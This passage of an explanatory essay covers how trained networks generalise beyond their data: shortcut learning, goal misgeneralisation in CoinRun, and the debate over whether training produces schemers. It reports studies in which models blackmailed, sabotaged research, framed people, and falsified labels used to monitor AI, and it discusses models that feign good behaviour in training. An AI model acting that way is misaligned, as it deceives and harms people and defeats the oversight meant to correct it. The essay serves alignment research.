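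However, the theory assumes that the short list of hidden variables grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Garnier-Brun, Kulka and Lucibello (2026), in *Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data*, consider this assumption too simple for hierarchical data, where a few hidden variables can influence every input. Pope and colleagues' results on resized dog pictures also suggest that the intrinsic dimension of images does not grow with the number of pixels.

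### Tree data with a few dominant causes

Garnier-Brun and colleagues study a much simpler hierarchy than the random hierarchy model. The label, +1 or −1, is the value at the root of a binary tree. Each node passes its value to two children, and each child independently flips it with probability ε. After ℓ levels there are N = 2^ℓ leaves, from which a linear classifier has to infer the label. With unlimited training data, the classifier learns to take a majority vote of the leaves, which is nearly optimal for this task.

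Suppose ε is 1 percent. If the vote in a very deep tree were Gaussian with the same mean and variance, it would be wrong about 7 times in 10 million. The real error is at least 1 percent, more than 10,000 times higher, because about 2 percent of the time exactly one of the root's two children has the wrong value. The half of the tree below that child then tends to vote the wrong way and cancel out the other half, so the majority vote is no better than a coin toss.

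The distribution of the vote stays non-Gaussian however many leaves a deeper tree adds, because a flip near the root affects a large share of them at once. The leaves therefore depend on each other too strongly for the usual universality argument to apply.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues therefore use a hybrid theory. It keeps the exact distribution of the vote, which is the direction in input space that carries the label, and treats variation in all other directions as Gaussian. They haven't proved this approximation valid, but its predictions closely matched the errors of logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on trees with 64 to 16,384 leaves. A fully Gaussian theory underestimated the error by orders of magnitude when ε was small.

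With more noise, the Gaussian theory works well. If ε is 12 percent, it predicts an error of about 27 percent for the majority vote in a very deep tree, which is very close to the exact value. If ε is above about 14.6 percent, the leaves of a very deep tree contain no information about the root, so no classifier can beat chance.

Covariances also largely determine how many examples the classifier needs before it clearly beats chance. At ε = 12 percent, the number of examples needed grows roughly as N^0.58, and is a little under 600 for 16,384 leaves. When ε is below about 8 percent, it doesn't grow with the number of leaves. A Gaussian theory can therefore correctly predict when learning starts even if its prediction of the final error is badly wrong.

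### Simple statistics first, higher-order ones later

Classes can also have identical means and covariances and be easy to tell apart. Suppose the input is a single number. In class A it is 2 with probability 1/5 and −1/2 otherwise, and in class B it is −2 with probability 1/5 and 1/2 otherwise. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, so their Gaussian substitutes are identical, and no classifier could do better than chance on them. On the original data, a classifier that labels positive numbers B and negative numbers A is wrong 20 percent of the time, and one that assigns each of the four values to its class is never wrong.

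Deep networks seem to use such higher-order differences only after learning simpler ones. Refinetti and colleagues (2022) call this the *distributional simplicity bias* in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*. They trained networks on a series of synthetic datasets that matched the real data in more and more of their statistics. At first, networks trained on the simplest versions did as well on real test data as networks trained on real data, but they later fell behind. The networks first used differences between the class means, then differences in covariances, and only later higher-order statistics. In Batterman and Woodward's example of a single artificial neuron, non-Gaussian statistics begin to improve the classifier only at the third order of approximation.

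Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training networks on real data and testing them on synthetic data. The synthetic data had the same low-order statistics as the real data but were otherwise as random as possible. If only means and covariances are fixed and the values are unbounded, the most random distribution is a Gaussian. The networks learned to classify the synthetic data well early in training but later lost this ability, so their loss on these data fell and then rose.

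Belrose and colleagues also edited real images from one class to give them the low-order statistics of another class, while changing them as little as possible. For example, adding the difference between the two classes' average images to each image matches only the means. Early in training, networks classified the edited images as the other class.

*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) had already found a similar order, in which gradient training starts with an essentially linear classifier and then makes it more complex. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) cites comparable findings that language models' predictions first follow the frequencies of single tokens, and that part of the network learns to predict from pairs of tokens early in training.

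This order may come partly from the data. The same position paper raises the possibility that networks learn the most frequent patterns first, and that the frequent patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, tend to be those that low-order statistics can describe. Experiments that use only natural data can't rule this out.

Karkada and colleagues controlled the target more closely by training ReLU networks with two hidden layers on individual Hermite polynomials, using both Gaussian inputs and CIFAR-like images. Training time was proportional to 1/√λ, with λ calculated from the covariances as before, so a function with a λ 100 times smaller took about 10 times as long to learn. When the features hardly changed during training, the time was proportional to 1/λ, as kernel theory predicts, and the same function would take 100 times as long. A Gaussian calculation can therefore predict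 the order in which even a feature-learning network learns such functions from images. But the researchers chose polynomials as the targets, and the networks didn't have to find the higher-order patterns that identify an object.

Gaussian inputs are therefore most reliable as a substitute for real data with kernel methods that use fairly wide kernels on complex images, with targets that combine many directions, and with deep networks early in training. In each case, the Gaussian inputs must have the same covariances as the real data. Belrose and colleagues' results are evidence against using the substitution to predict a deep network's final accuracy on photographs, because by the end of training the network no longer classifies the matched synthetic images well. The substitution can fail even for a linear classifier with unlimited examples if a few hidden causes dominate the data.

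## What training data leave open on other inputs

Test error measures a trained network's performance only on inputs from the data distribution, so it does not reflect the network's poor performance on the matched synthetic images. Generalisation bounds and scaling laws concern the same kind of error. In use, a network may also receive inputs that were rare or impossible in that distribution.

### Equal test error, different behaviour elsewhere

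Suppose a network makes no errors on 10,000 test examples. We can then be 95 percent confident that its generalisation error is below 0.03 percent. If no group of inputs is more than 100 times as common in use as it was in the data distribution, the error in use is at most 100 times as high, or 3 percent. But if some inputs in use lie outside the support of the data distribution, no such multiple exists, and the test gives no limit on the error for those inputs. Nearly all ordinary test images lie within the support, even though they lie outside the convex hull of the training set.

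A predictor with two weights shows how this freedom arises. Each input has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the correct label is x₁, which is either +1 or −1. In all the training data, x₂ happens to equal 2x₁. The predictor outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

1. On the training data, the output is (w₁ + 2w₂)x₁, so any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 give exactly the right answer. The weights (1, 0) use only x₁, and the weights (0, 0.5) use only x₂.
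2. On a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2, these two predictors output 1 and −1.
3. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting with both weights at zero, always changes w₂ by twice as much as w₁, because x₂ is twice as large. It ends at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4.
4. On the new input, the trained predictor outputs 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which has the wrong sign.

More data of the same kind would not change the result. If x₂ had been half as large as x₁ instead of twice as large, the same procedure would have given the right sign. The learner's inductive bias therefore determines the answer, and here that bias depends on the scale of the features, which is unrelated to which feature is correct.

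Now suppose that x₂ = −2x₁ in 2 percent of the training examples. Only the weights (1, 0) fit all the examples, but a predictor that uses only x₂ is still right on 98 percent of them. Gradient descent corrects the remaining error about 78 times more slowly than it learns what the two features have in common.

A cow detector trained and tested on pictures of cows in grassy fields may rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, *Alignment via Generalization*, 2026).

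### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment of this kind uses reinforcement learning, in which a network (the agent) chooses actions and training makes actions that lead to reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end.

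When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent remains competent in a new setting but behaves as if it had a goal other than the one training rewarded. It differs from an ordinary failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible.

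The agent's score on the moved coins can overstate how well it seeks the coin, because an agent running to the right often touches the coin by accident. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, against 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have scored higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

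Reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward in every training level, so training on more such levels could not have favoured one goal over the other. But Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin much more reliably when its position was random in 2 percent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 percent of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

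A little variety in the training data was less effective in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

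In another maze, the reward during training was a yellow line, and the test offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Either choice is consistent with the training data, which don't show whether colour or shape matters.

Even two parts of one agent can extrapolate differently from the same data. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its actions, and a critic, which predicted future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and continued to the right all 114 times. If the actor had followed the critic, the agent would have stayed at the wall.

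### Data, internal structure and safety

The CoinRun researchers knew which two features coincided, but nobody can list all the features that coincide in a large language model's training data. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that testing alone therefore can't make such models safe. They define *alignment* as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants. Their argument has four steps.

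1. Networks with equal performance on the training data can compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on other inputs.
2. These differences come from the networks' internal algorithms and representations.
3. Patterns in the training data shape those algorithms. Most alignment methods, such as training on examples of good behaviour or on human preferences, work by changing the data.
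4. To predict what such a method will do in new situations, we therefore need to understand how data shape internal structure and how that structure determines behaviour.

They add that a network may fail to learn the intended behaviour even when the data single it out. This point rests on *singular learning theory*, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks. After n training examples, the theory gives each region of weight space a probability. The most probable region is roughly the one around the solution with the lowest value of

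nℓ + λ ln n,

where ℓ is the solution's average loss and λ, the *local learning coefficient*, measures its complexity. The loss term grows in proportion to n, but the complexity term only as its logarithm.

Suppose the intended solution's loss is 0.001 lower than a simple shortcut's, but its λ is higher by 50. The shortcut is then more probable as long as n/ln n is below 50/0.001 = 50,000, which holds up to about 670,000 examples, and the intended solution is more probable beyond that.

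The theorem concerns Bayesian learning, not gradient descent, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge. They cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which gradient descent behaved similarly. Transformers learning a regression task first approached a simpler solution and then moved to a more complex one. The simpler solution generalised, however, while the more complex one memorised. The theory therefore predicts a preference for simple solutions when data are limited, but these solutions need not be bad. It gives reason to expect harm only if, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume, human values are complex and simpler rules exist that comply with them on most training inputs.

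Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that trial and error will be enough. They reply that trial and error was enough for early steam engines, but engines at extreme pressures caused fatal accidents until engineers had a theory of heat. The second is that networks are too complicated to understand. They reply that researchers have already found interpretable structure in large language models, though they accept that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

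The historical analogy makes their position plausible but does not show that such understanding is necessary. Langosco and colleagues improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour without any theory of its internal structure. However, they needed to know to vary the coin's position, and the case for theory is strongest where nobody knows what to vary.

### How far alignment training carries over

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in language models made by their employer, Anthropic. Their tests put a model in fictional situations where it could pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, further training on different datasets and measured how often it then took the unethical option.

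| Further training data | Size in tokens | Rate of misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in situations like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the model explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with such explanations | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

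The advice dataset differs most from the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on it nevertheless worked as well on the tests as training on a dataset 28 times as large that closely resembled them. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit of a wider range of behaviour. Training on situations like those in the tests reduced misaligned behaviour on the tests but not on held-out audits. A developer who looked only at the tests would therefore have overestimated the improvement.

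The quality of the advice mattered a lot. A model had rewritten each answer to better match Claude's constitution, a document about the character and values Claude should have. Without this step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19 percent.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because the safety training for Claude 4 consisted mostly of ordinary chats, whereas in the tests models act on their own using software tools. They suggest that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned from its initial training text, which includes science fiction about badly behaved AI. In one test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the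 stories weren't about blackmail.

Superficial variety also helped. When the researchers added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to chats used in reinforcement learning, the models improved somewhat faster on the tests, even though the tools were never useful for the task. As with the moved coins, the added variety may have made it harder for good behaviour to depend on features that all the training examples shared.

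These results show that training can carry over to quite different situations, and that this depends more on the content of the data than on their resemblance to the test. But Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why their best methods work, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test. The improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, but Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* did not test whether gains from related methods survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI.

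### Testing on requirements left out of training

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a formal version of testing on situations unlike the training data. They describe the intended behaviour as many requirements, each with its own loss function, input distribution and maximum acceptable loss. A self-driving car, for example, might have one requirement for ordinary roads and another for rare hazards. Developers train the system on some requirements and test it on other requirements drawn from the same source.

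A model's violation of a requirement is the amount by which its loss exceeds the acceptable maximum, on a scale from 0 to 1. Testing can estimate how much the average squared violation differs between the training requirements and new ones. To estimate this difference to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, one simple method has been proved to need 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 test examples. A more elaborate method needs fewer examples when high precision is required.

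The guarantee holds however the system was trained, but it covers only requirements from the source that supplied the test. If people never think of a certain kind of requirement, it has zero probability in that source, so the guarantee does not cover it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that choosing requirements that capture what people intend remains an open problem.

### The counting argument and its parody

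Some people expect models to behave badly outside the training data because there are so many ways to go wrong. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* examines a version of this argument about *schemers*, which are models that behave well in training only as a means to some other goal. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well, while a schemer could have almost any goal. On this argument, there are "more" schemers that score well, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

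Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that networks always overfit. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰⁸ functions from pairs to sums fit the training set. Only about one in 10¹⁸⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of these functions gives the right sum for more than half of the other pairs, yet the trained network generalised.

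Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. In an experiment that Belrose and Pope cite, networks deliberately trained to do this had test accuracy near chance, while ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5 percent.

They conclude that the mistake is to give every possibility equal probability, as in the uniform average over functions behind the no free lunch theorem. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. In Bertrand's paradox, for example, one asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it, with its corners on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints uniformly, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre uniformly, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint uniformly.

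Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a goal that is separate from the rest of its behaviour and could be drawn at random from a list. They think an AI system learns many habits that depend on context, which people may then describe as a goal. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

### Counting algorithms or weights instead

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that one should count algorithms, or settings of the weights, rather than functions. If the training data are points on a line, only one function is that line, while many others memorise the points and behave differently elsewhere. But a huge number of programs compute the line, because most of their bits can be padding, as in Buzaglo and colleagues' bit strings. The argument no longer predicts overfitting if one counts programs.

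A commenter on the essay made the related point that appealing to the number of bad goals and appealing to the simplicity of having one amount to the same argument. Suppose specifying the goal of being helpful takes 20 bits. If those bits are random, the chance of getting that goal is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Equivalently, a program that leaves the goal unspecified is 20 bits shorter than one that specifies it, so it is about a million times as probable under a prior that halves a program's probability with each extra bit.

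This calculation assumes that a model stores its goal in a separate place and that training does not favour any particular goal. The training data would not favour any goal if every possible goal led the model to behave well in training. The CoinRun agent was far too simple to behave well with every goal, and would have scored badly with a random one.

Belrose answered that whether more weight settings produce schemers than honest models is an empirical question. She also thought a correct calculation would use the actual distribution of a network's initial weights, and saw no reason to call that a counting argument. Hubinger would accept a count over network weights but said nobody understands the weights well enough to do one. Both sides therefore reject the uniform count over functions, but neither has a count over weights.

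In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Belrose and Adam Scherlis later estimated the volume of weight space around a trained network in which other networks behave almost identically. For a small language model with 31 million weights, they put the chance of drawing such a network at random at about one in 10³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

As in earlier experiments, networks deliberately trained to fit the training data but generalise badly ended up with a smaller volume than networks that generalised well. For much of training, however, their volume was larger. The final volumes are consistent with the volume hypothesis, but Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. Nobody has made a similar comparison between schemers and honest models.

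### What ignorance justifies

Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument, which he grants isn't rigorous. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think that training avoids them.

Carlsmith, replying to Belrose and Pope, compared the problem to guessing where a man called Bob had dinner in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should assign a high probability to a Chinese restaurant. Suppose we then learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to expect the cinema, but that mistake tells us little about his taste in food. Carlsmith argues that, similarly, it was reasonable to take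 overfitting seriously before seeing the evidence, and learning that networks don't overfit doesn't by itself make scheming unlikely.

To draw that conclusion, he says, one would have to identify what training favours and show that schemers lack it. If training favours simplicity, for example, schemers might benefit, because their goals can be simple. Carlsmith considers this a weak argument for scheming, since a schemer also has to do extra reasoning. Belrose and Pope think the known biases of networks count against scheming, partly because networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, and a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle cues. Carlsmith agrees that good evidence of this kind should outweigh any count.

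His reply is a persuasive defence of uncertainty, but it doesn't support a particular probability. The restaurant example works because restaurants are natural units to count and each plausibly attracts a similar number of diners. Nobody has identified comparable units for the ways a model could become a schemer.

### Why success on test data does not settle the matter

The failure of the uniform count removes one reason to expect bad behaviour outside the training distribution. It doesn't show that behaviour there will be good, because most of the evidence against overfitting comes from test examples that resemble the training data. The same is true of evidence about weight space. For instance, Pakman and colleagues measured typical interpolators on ordinary test images. Belrose and Pope cite work by Miller and colleagues in which training performance predicted test performance even on fairly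 different data, but the correct answer in those tasks was already clear from the training data.

The CoinRun agents had not overfitted either, since they played new levels well as long as the coin was at the end. They had learned to go right, a simple rule that fitted all the training levels. When a few training levels had the coin elsewhere, agents learned to go for the coin, although countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels. A preference for simple rules can therefore explain both results. It makes a small amount of varied data effective, but it can also favour a shortcut when the shortcut fits the training data.

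Varied training data can correct a shortcut only if the shortcut raises the loss on some of the examples. A schemer, a model that behaves well in training to protect a different goal, would also behave well on added examples if it recognised them as training, so they might not remove that goal. Whether gradient training produces schemers depends on its inductive bias, which cannot be inferred from a low test error or from a count that gives equal weight to every model that fits the data.
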